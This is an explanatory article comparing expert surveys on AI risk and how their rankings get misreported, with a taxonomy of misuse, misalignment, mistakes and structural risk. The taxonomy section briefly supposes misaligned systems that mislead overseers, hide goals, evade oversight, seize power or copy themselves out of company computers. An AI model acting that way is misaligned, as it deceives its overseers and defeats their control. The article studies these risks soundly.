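# How public debate misrepresents which AI risks experts rank highest

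## Kinds of AI risk and kinds of expert

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm in many ways, from fraud with cloned voices to human extinction, the worst case that researchers discuss. People who argue about these dangers in public often cite what AI experts fear most, but their accounts differ widely. One claim is that half of AI researchers see a real chance of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticizes the survey behind this claim, reported that half of respondents put the probability at 5% or more. A rival claim is that only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction. That figure comes from a team at University College London (UCL), who wrote it up in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a title that continues "Our survey suggests not".

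Both claims rest on surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023, usually called the AI Impacts survey after the organisation that ran it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to the UCL survey from mid-2024. The AI Impacts team asked for the probability of a defined outcome. The UCL team asked respondents to write down the one thing that most worried them, then sorted the answers into categories. Whether the results conflict depends on what counts as a risk and what it means for a risk to rank highest.

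### Four causes of harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, sorts AI risks by who or what drives the harm, because different drivers call for different remedies. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks.) Its four categories are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

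Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, as when a hacker uses one to help attack a power network. The system may work exactly as designed. Shah and colleagues also require that the user act against the developer's wishes, which excludes a company or government that uses its own system against other people. This suits a developer's safety plan, but it is too narrow for describing what experts fear. One respondent quoted by O'Donovan and colleagues counted armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations" among the users to worry about. Misuse here means any harm a person deliberately does with an AI system, whoever built it.

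Misalignment risks come from the AI system itself, when it pursues goals or acts in ways that its developers did not intend. For example, it might give an answer that satisfies its human overseers despite having information that the answer is wrong. Shah and colleagues write that such a system "knowingly" causes harm, but their definition does not require conscious intent. The cause only has to lie in the system or its training, such as a flawed reward or a goal that nobody chose. Misalignment therefore includes a loan-screening program that has learned to reject applicants from minority groups, even though people would not call it a rogue machine.

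A mistake has a cause outside the AI system. The system lacks some fact about the world, and neither human nor machine intends the result. Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. In their less serious example, a system tells a user at a funeral a joke about death that would normally be funny.

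Structural risk comes from incentives, competition or the interaction of many parties, with no single party at fault. Writers on AI used to divide risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories consider only the final step in a chain of causes. They suggested imagining that one person, either the malicious user or the careless engineer, behaved differently. If the danger would stay about the same, its source is the structure of the situation. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which on one disputed reading helped to bring on the war.

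Dafoe later co-wrote the DeepMind paper, which keeps the same test in its definition of structural risk. The paper also splits the old category of accidents in two, because "accident" had covered both cases where a system lacks a fact and cases where it has learned the wrong goal.

The four kinds of risk overlap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Whether the crash counts as an accident or a structural failure depends on how far back one traces the causes. *Misalignment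 or misuse?* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues more generally that social structure shapes the other kinds of risk as well as forming a kind of its own.

The labels also imply different things about blame. In the comments on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, remarked that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. A company that rushes to release a dangerous system could therefore benefit from having the outcome called structural.

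Shah and colleagues say that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Other schemes divide the risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three headings (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks), and "malfunctions" covers both misalignment and mistakes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists schemes with two to six headings. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery and colleagues (2024) took risks from dozens of published frameworks and coded each by who or what causes it, whether it is intentional, and when it occurs. Of these risks, 35% were presented as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The most common combination (18%) was a human acting on purpose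 with a system already in use, followed by an AI system causing unintended harm after its release (14%). Shah and colleagues' scheme has an advantage over most of these for interpreting surveys because it separates the bad user, the bad goal, the missing fact and the bad incentive, which respondents often think of separately.

### Cause and severity

Any of the four causes can in principle lead to any level of harm. The grid below therefore separates cause from severity, as Grey and Segerie (2025) do in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety. Most of the grid's examples come from Shah and colleagues, but those for structural risk come from Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

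| Cause | Moderate harm | Extreme harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | A fraudster imitates a relative's voice in a scam call | Terrorists use AI to design and release a pandemic virus |
| Misalignment | A loan-screening system learns to reject minority applicants | A system hides its real goal, evades its overseers and takes power from people for good |
| Mistake | A system running a power grid overloads a line that needed repair | A research system develops a destructive technology without registering the danger |
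| Structural risk | Firms replace workers because AI has become cheaper | States fear that AI can find their hidden nuclear submarines, and one strikes first in a crisis |

Some cells are more plausible than others. Shah and colleagues think a mistake alone is unlikely to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering already guards against it. They make exceptions mainly for military uses and research into new technologies.

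"Existential risk" belongs in the columns of this grid. The term means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe disempowerment, whatever the cause. Extinction could follow from an engineered pandemic (misuse), a system that escapes control (misalignment), or an arms race (structural risk). We therefore can't infer from a researcher's fear of extinction what she thinks will cause it, or from her fear of misalignment how severe she expects the outcome to be.

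"Loss of control", meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is another term that does not specify a cause. Shah and colleagues classify it as misalignment when a system actively evades its overseers, and as a structural risk when people gradually hand over political and economic decisions until they cannot take them back.

Getting from a cause of AI risk to the worst outcome requires a separate argument. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent disempowerment of people who may still live in comfort. They point out that humans live across the globe in very different conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. Two researchers can therefore agree on how likely misalignment is and still give very different odds of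 extinction.

Surveys do not always separate the dimensions. The UCL survey's list of worries includes "existential risk", which is an outcome, alongside causes such as "malicious use" and "alignment and control". A respondent who feared extinction but wrote only about AI that does not share human interests could be counted under alignment. The list also has a separate code for "misuse", which O'Donovan and colleagues define as incorrect or inappropriate use, so it includes carelessness.

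Researchers also define severity terms differently. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, but leaves room for recovery. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) use a threshold of, for example, a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. By the second definition, a cyberattack on banks that cost 100 billion dollars and killed nobody would be a catastrophe. Readers therefore can't interpret a report that "experts expect a catastrophe" very well unless it gives the threshold.

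### Who counts as an expert

Judging the different causes of AI risk takes different kinds of knowledge. Someone who designs learning algorithms may be well placed to judge misalignment but have no special insight into how hard it is to grow a virus or how generals behave in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked for social scientists and historians to join the discussion for this reason. Yet public debate tends to treat "AI experts" as a single group. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study, describes the community that political leaders defer to as an overlapping set of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers. When many of them signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, cited it as a warning from "scientists and experts". The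 study notes that this glossed over deep divisions among them.

At least five groups appear in the evidence. The largest consists of people who publish AI papers. Grace and colleagues invited authors from six leading venues. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a wider group, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it; 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. These people know the technology first-hand, but Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that shape AI.

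Risk and governance specialists study AI's harms directly. The 272 members of Saeri and colleagues' panel needed at least two years in a relevant job, or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance, and for most questions they rated only risks within their own competence. This makes their ratings better informed, but the researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

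Forecasters qualify as experts through a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, though they often know less about AI than specialists do. According to Saeri and colleagues, research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best forecasters do. This does not show which group is right about AI, because nobody has a track record of predicting events that have never happened.

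Company staff see new systems before outsiders do, and their employers profit from selling those systems. Safety researchers, the last group, work on making AI systems do what people intend and on limiting the damage when they do not. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many highly skilled machine-learning experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher probabilities of disaster. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether studying AI risk makes people more worried or worried people are more likely to study it.

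One person can belong to several groups. Shah and his co-authors, for example, work for a company, do safety research and publish papers. People in the same group can also disagree. Field contrasts two computer scientists on P(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. Roman Yampolskiy puts his at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers the chance effectively zero.

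### What "ranked highest" can mean

Even if a survey reaches the right experts and defines its risks clearly, "the risk that experts rank highest" can mean four things.

The highest-ranked risk can mean the one named most often as people's greatest worry. The UCL survey measures this with the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Because respondents name only one risk, a risk that all of them considered the second worst would score zero.

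The highest-ranked risk can also mean the one that people rate as deserving the most concern. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Many risks can score high at once on such a scale. But Grace and colleagues note that a high score may mean that a scenario is likely, that it would be disastrous, or both, and that their data cannot separate these.

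A third meaning is the risk that experts think is most likely to happen. Familiar harms tend to rank higher in this sense. AI already spreads false information, for example, so that harm is almost certain, regardless of how serious one thinks the damage is.

The last is the risk with the most expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its size, summed over all outcomes. Suppose one danger has a 90% chance of killing 1,000 people and another has a 1% chance of killing a million. The first is ninety times as likely, but its expected toll is 900 deaths, against 10,000 for the second. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advice to set priorities this way. Their own severity score is close to expected harm but not the same. Panel members spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, numbered 1 to 5, and the score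 is the average level. The step from "severe" to "catastrophic" therefore counts for no more than the step from "negligible" to "minor", though it represents far more deaths.

The same experts can rank risks differently depending on whether they are asked about concern or severity. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, the combined category of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth of 24, but it ranked twentieth by severity. Part of the gap may reflect who answered, since all the experts could choose among all the risks but scored severity only for those they knew well.

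Experts can see a real chance that AI causes extinction and still worry more about other risks. Suppose 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction at 5% but worry more about deepfakes, which they see every day. All 100 would report a real chance of extinction if asked for a probability, but none would mention it if asked for their greatest worry.

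## What surveys of AI researchers found

The AI Impacts survey is a real version of this imagined case, because its organisers asked the same researchers how much concern various harms deserve and how likely extinction is. The UCL team asked a different, wider group to name their single greatest worry. Smaller surveys cover topics that these two treat only briefly, such as how researchers weigh AI's risks against its benefits and how much they know about AI safety.

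### Who answered

Grace and colleagues ran the AI Impacts survey from 5 to 24 October 2023. They wrote to more than 20,000 recent authors, and 15% took part. They paid respondents and gave few hints about the subject in the invitation, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to reply. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so committed campaigners are unlikely to have dominated the sample. To keep the questionnaire short, they gave most questions to random subsets of respondents, so the number of answers varies between results.

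O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a broader group of researchers. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI categories of arXiv, a website for papers that may not yet have appeared in a journal. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, without offering payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. 7,595 people began it, 5,318 finished, and the team kept 4,260 responses for analysis. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began, while the responses kept for analysis come from about 4.3% of the people invited.

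The UCL respondents were 81% men. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China, and the questionnaire was available only in English. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people who chose to answer differ somewhat from those who did not. Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias in their own survey and found none large enough to change the results much, but nobody can directly check the views of the 85% who did not answer.

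### How much concern each harm deserves

In the AI Impacts survey, 1,345 people rated the eleven scenarios as deserving no, a little, substantial or extreme concern. The table follows the order of Grace and colleagues' chart, from most to least extreme concern. The percentages combine the "substantial" and "extreme" ratings.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
| --- | --- |
| AI makes false information, such as deepfakes, easy to spread | 86% |
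| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers control their people with AI | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Biased AI systems make existing injustices worse | Over 30% |
| A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | Over 30% |
| People spend time with AI systems instead of with each other | Over 30% |
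| Near-full automation leaves most people without economic power | 47% |
| Very powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reduce the human role in decisions | Over 30% |
| Near-full automation makes it hard for people to find meaning in life | Over 30% |

The engineered-virus scenario ties for third place by combined percentage but comes fifth in the chart, so one set of ratings can produce two rankings. In both, the top five scenarios are harms that people could cause with AI systems that obey them or that could result from how an economy distributes the gains from AI. Of the two misalignment scenarios, a sudden catastrophe from badly set goals comes seventh and a gradual loss of human influence over decisions comes tenth.

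Misalignment ranked seventh, but many respondents still considered it important. Grace and colleagues showed some of them a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may do exactly what it was asked and still produce a result nobody wanted. Of those who saw it, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. A researcher who holds these views might well rate misaligned goals below deepfakes for now.

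O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL also gave their respondents a list of harms copied from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Researchers and the public picked the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while the researchers ranked reduced contact between people fourth. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample came only from Britain, though the team found no substantial differences when it looked separately at researchers based in Britain.

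False information therefore ranked at or near the top in two surveys with different samples and lists. It also worries the American public. In a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Grace and colleagues, 85% of respondents were concerned about misleading video and audio. Researchers and the public agree less closely about jobs. Unemployment from AI was an important concern for 50% of respondents in the YouGov poll, 68% in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll and 47% of the AI researchers. Grace and colleagues suggest that the wording explains part of the gap, since the researchers rated a far more extreme scenario, in which automation leaves most people economically powerless.

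### The single greatest worry

The UCL team asked about respondents' greatest worry with a blank box instead of a list, which would have suggested answers, and 3,718 people wrote something. The team explained on Responsible AI UK's website that it valued the answers as a guide to how people close to the technology perceive its risks, not as predictions.

O'Donovan and colleagues first tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team refined them into a final set of 51. Although the question asked for one thing, an answer could be placed in up to three categories, so the published percentages add up to about 137%.

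The most common code was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%, or roughly 125 answers. That figure doesn't include everyone whose main worry was very powerful AI, because related answers were also coded as "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%).

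The most common code applied to only about one answer in nine, and the order of the codes depends on how finely the team divided them. About a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so concerns about how people use AI formed the largest cluster by a clear margin. These respondents worried more about users than about the technology itself. One was worried not about a rogue superintelligence "but about how people deploy way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit".

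When researchers named their worries, the public's misunderstanding of AI accounted for 5.4% of answers and hype for 5.1%, so each came up more often than existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question did not specify whose concerns or which risks, so the result does not show that these respondents thought concerns about extinction came from misunderstanding.

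Respondents' worries about AI varied with their expectations of it. Among UCL respondents who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. By contrast, 2% of the first group and 10% of the second named hype. Women named bias more often than men (8% against 4%), and people in companies named job losses somewhat more often than people in universities.

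O'Donovan and colleagues infer from the answers that researchers tend to regard AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. The prominence of everyday uses and harms supports this, but 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, although the survey did not define "artificial general intelligence". Many respondents evidently expect very capable AI but worry most about other things.

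### The chance of extinction

The AI Impacts organisers asked about extinction in four ways. They first asked all respondents a general question, which was to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of "extremely bad". The organisers then randomly assigned each person one of three more direct questions, which counted permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity alongside extinction. The figures come from the journal article and the earlier version of the paper by Grace and colleagues.

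| Outcome whose chance respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

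The mean is well above the median in every row because a minority gave very high numbers. On the general question, one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. The median better represents a typical respondent, but it doesn't show this group or those who answered zero or close to zero.

The range from 38% to 51% reflects differences in wording, not a margin of error around one number. The third row shows how much wording can matter. People asked about extinction from failure to control AI gave higher estimates than people asked about extinction from AI by any route, even though the first is one case of the second and so cannot be more likely. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome more believable.

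Respondents' forecasts of AI progress give another reason not to treat the percentages as measured odds. Together, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. They treat such wording effects as evidence that even the averages are not an accurate guide.

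The survey is better evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously. On the general question, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%, and seniority made little difference to the estimates. Other surveys that Grace and colleagues cite also found concern, but less of it. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers, whose median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked people who publish on computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of 327 respondents, 36% agreed. Agreeing that something is plausible takes less conviction than giving it a 10% chance, so if anything this group seems less worried than the AI Impacts respondents.

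### Hope alongside fear

Researchers who see a chance of disaster are often optimists. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Similarly, 59% of those who expected more bad than good gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A majority of respondents put some probability on both extremes, and most of this overlap is lost if they are counted only as optimists or pessimists.

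The UCL respondents were more positive still. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9% thought the risks are greater. Among the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Researchers and the public thus disagree much more about AI's benefits than about which harms to expect from it.

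Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) studied this mixture of hope and fear directly. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the study surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, about 8% of those contacted, and used a statistical method to group them by their patterns of answers. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists compared with 21.2% of the public, was ambivalent, meaning that its members saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% of the scientists were positive about AI, 9.5% were sceptical, 28.8% were labelled ambiguous, and almost none were indifferent.

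According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of 1,013 AI experts with the American public similarly found that the experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation. A researcher's optimism about AI is therefore poor evidence that they oppose regulating AI companies.

Researchers can doubt the current technology and still care about risk. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 77% would prioritize designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The first result is compatible with the UCL finding that half of researchers consider AGI inevitable, because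 someone can expect it to arrive eventually by another method.

### Familiarity with safety ideas

None of these surveys explains why researchers who work on the same technology disagree so much about its dangers. One possible reason is that many have never encountered the arguments. Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 graduate students, researchers and engineers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Participants rated how well they knew various concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

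Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. The share was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. But the safety researchers knew less than the others about some technical ideas in machine learning.

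Participants who knew the safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the relationship was fairly weak overall. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

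Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But worry may just as easily lead people to the research, and safety researchers know the terms because of their jobs. About ten safety researchers took part, most of them recruited through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Even a group this small could account for part of the correlation.

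Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four randomly assigned texts, then rated the nine statements again. Three texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither general intelligence nor extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance, and very different texts had similar effects. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect a good argument to make more difference. However, a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and some participants dropped out before the end.

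The answers to the nine statements also show that one sample can easily support opposite summaries. Of Field's participants, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a researcher can think that public warnings go too far and still want colleagues to take the danger seriously.

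### The age of the evidence

The two largest surveys predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. The AI Impacts respondents answered less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, and the UCL respondents answered in the summer of 2024. The results can look newer than they are because the AI Impacts paper appeared in a journal in October 2025 and the UCL paper in March 2026.

It is hard to predict how researchers would answer the same questions now. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, ChatGPT came out and the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet Grace and colleagues found that the mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median had stayed at 5% since the first round in 2016. The organisers invited researchers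 who had published at six venues in 2023 and only two in 2022, but respondents from the two original venues held much the same views as the full sample, so the change in sample probably does not explain the drop.

The share of respondents who thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did at the time rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Respondents disagreed about whether AI progress should slow down. When Grace and colleagues asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

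A more recent survey suggests greater caution. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping development of the most capable systems, according to the news article *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026). This figure combines people who want a slower pace with people who want a halt, and the two groups would support very different laws. It also doesn't show how far opinion has moved since 2023, because the AI Impacts question had no option to stop and was about what would make people optimistic, not what they favoured.

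Concern about AI's dangers was already common among researchers in 2023, when most respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Support for a slowdown, a narrower position, may well have spread since then. Sandle describes unease about the pace of AI as no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners.

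## What risk specialists and forecasters rank highest

Most respondents to the AI Impacts and UCL surveys work on AI itself. Other researchers have put similar questions to people who study AI's harms for a living or who have a record of accurate forecasts. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked risk specialists to rate 24 kinds of AI risk for the MIT Delphi study. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate. A much smaller project consists of interviews with 25 researchers about a single danger, the automation of AI research.

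### How the MIT panel worked

The Delphi method pools expert opinion over several rounds. Between rounds, the experts read one another's reasons, so someone who misread a definition or missed an argument can change their answer. The reasons are anonymous, so nobody has to defer to the most senior expert. Saeri and colleagues collected the first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, panel members saw how everyone's ratings were distributed, read the reasons, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The questionnaire came with people's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

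The MIT team tested for consensus, a common aim of Delphi studies, on who is vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it, but not on severity. The experts differed sharply on the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment and the concentration of power. The published figures average these differing estimates, so a figure of 20% doesn't mean that experts agree there is a 20% chance.

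According to *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative invited 826 people from its own database and through referrals, and 163 of them took part. It found the other panel members through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. The panel included risk managers at large companies, government policymakers, professors, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. Only nine members reported working for a leading AI company, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

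For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by September 2030. The share given to the top level is the expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The scale defined each level for ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
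| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | An authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

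The levels are wide. A disaster that killed 200 people and one that killed 900,000 would both be "severe". An outcome can also count as catastrophic because of harm in a single area, so a 20% chance of catastrophe isn't the same as a 20% chance of a million deaths. Harms at the same level in different areas may not be equally bad either. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to one million. They originally set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it after experts who tested the scale found it too low. Some of the harms on the list already cost more than that each year. After the change, a loss of $50 billion doesn't fall into any level.

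The experts rated every risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The team kept the second description short because it feared that specific numbers would steer the experts' answers. As a result, experts may have imagined different measures, such as a few company audits or a system of licences.

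### The five most severe risks

The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, ordered by their chance of catastrophe. The 95% confidence intervals show how much the panel's average might have differed with another sample of similar experts, but they don't measure how accurate the experts are.

| Risk | What it covers | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
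| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | AI systems gain abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People use AI to attack computers, develop weapons or cause mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | AI concentrates power and wealth among those who control it | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
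| Competitive dynamics | Companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | AI systems unintentionally produce or spread falsehoods | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order is uncertain. The highest and lowest mean severity in the table differ by only 0.05 points. The intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap, and all five include 17.5%. The gap of almost nine percentage points between dangerous capabilities and false information is probably too large to be due to chance, but the top four could easily have come out in a different order. Panel members also scored only the risks they knew, so comparing two risks partly means comparing two groups of people. For example, 120 members claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics.

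Two of the five, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities, are conditions that make other harms more likely. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", because companies and countries that fear falling behind have reasons to neglect safety. A criminal could exploit dangerous capabilities, a misaligned system could use them against its developers' wishes, or they could cause harm through an unintended failure. We therefore can't tell from this category's top rating whether the experts feared misuse more than misalignment.

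Weapons and cyberattacks, by contrast, are plainly misuse. Slattery says they rate highly because AI is especially good at writing code and finding patterns, and most modern infrastructure depends on software that attackers can probe for weaknesses.

The false information category in this list covers accidental errors by AI systems, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. Deliberate propaganda belongs to a separate category, "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", which did not make the top five. The MIT result is therefore weaker support than it looks for the finding that AI researchers worry about deepfakes.

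### Where misalignment placed

Misalignment did not make the top five by average severity either. But Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations would cut its chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% under business as usual. That is close to the figure for competitive dynamics and clearly higher than the figure for false information.

One risk can be more likely than another to be catastrophic and still have a lower average severity. Suppose experts give one risk a 20% chance of being catastrophic (level 5) and an 80% chance of being minor (level 2), for an average of 2.6. They give a second risk a 10% chance of being catastrophic and a 90% chance of being substantial (level 3), for an average of 3.2. The second risk has the higher average severity, although it is half as likely to be catastrophic.

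The written comments suggest that something like this happened with misalignment. Some panel members thought it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others considered it implausible with current kinds of AI. One of the more worried members expected that by 2030 AI systems could reliably complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would enable long and sophisticated attacks on infrastructure.

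The category's name, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", may have lowered its score. One panel member objected that harm comes from "human values imprinted into the model", not from the AI's own goals. But the full definition includes bad behaviour that people accidentally introduce during design and training, so this expert was arguably describing misalignment.

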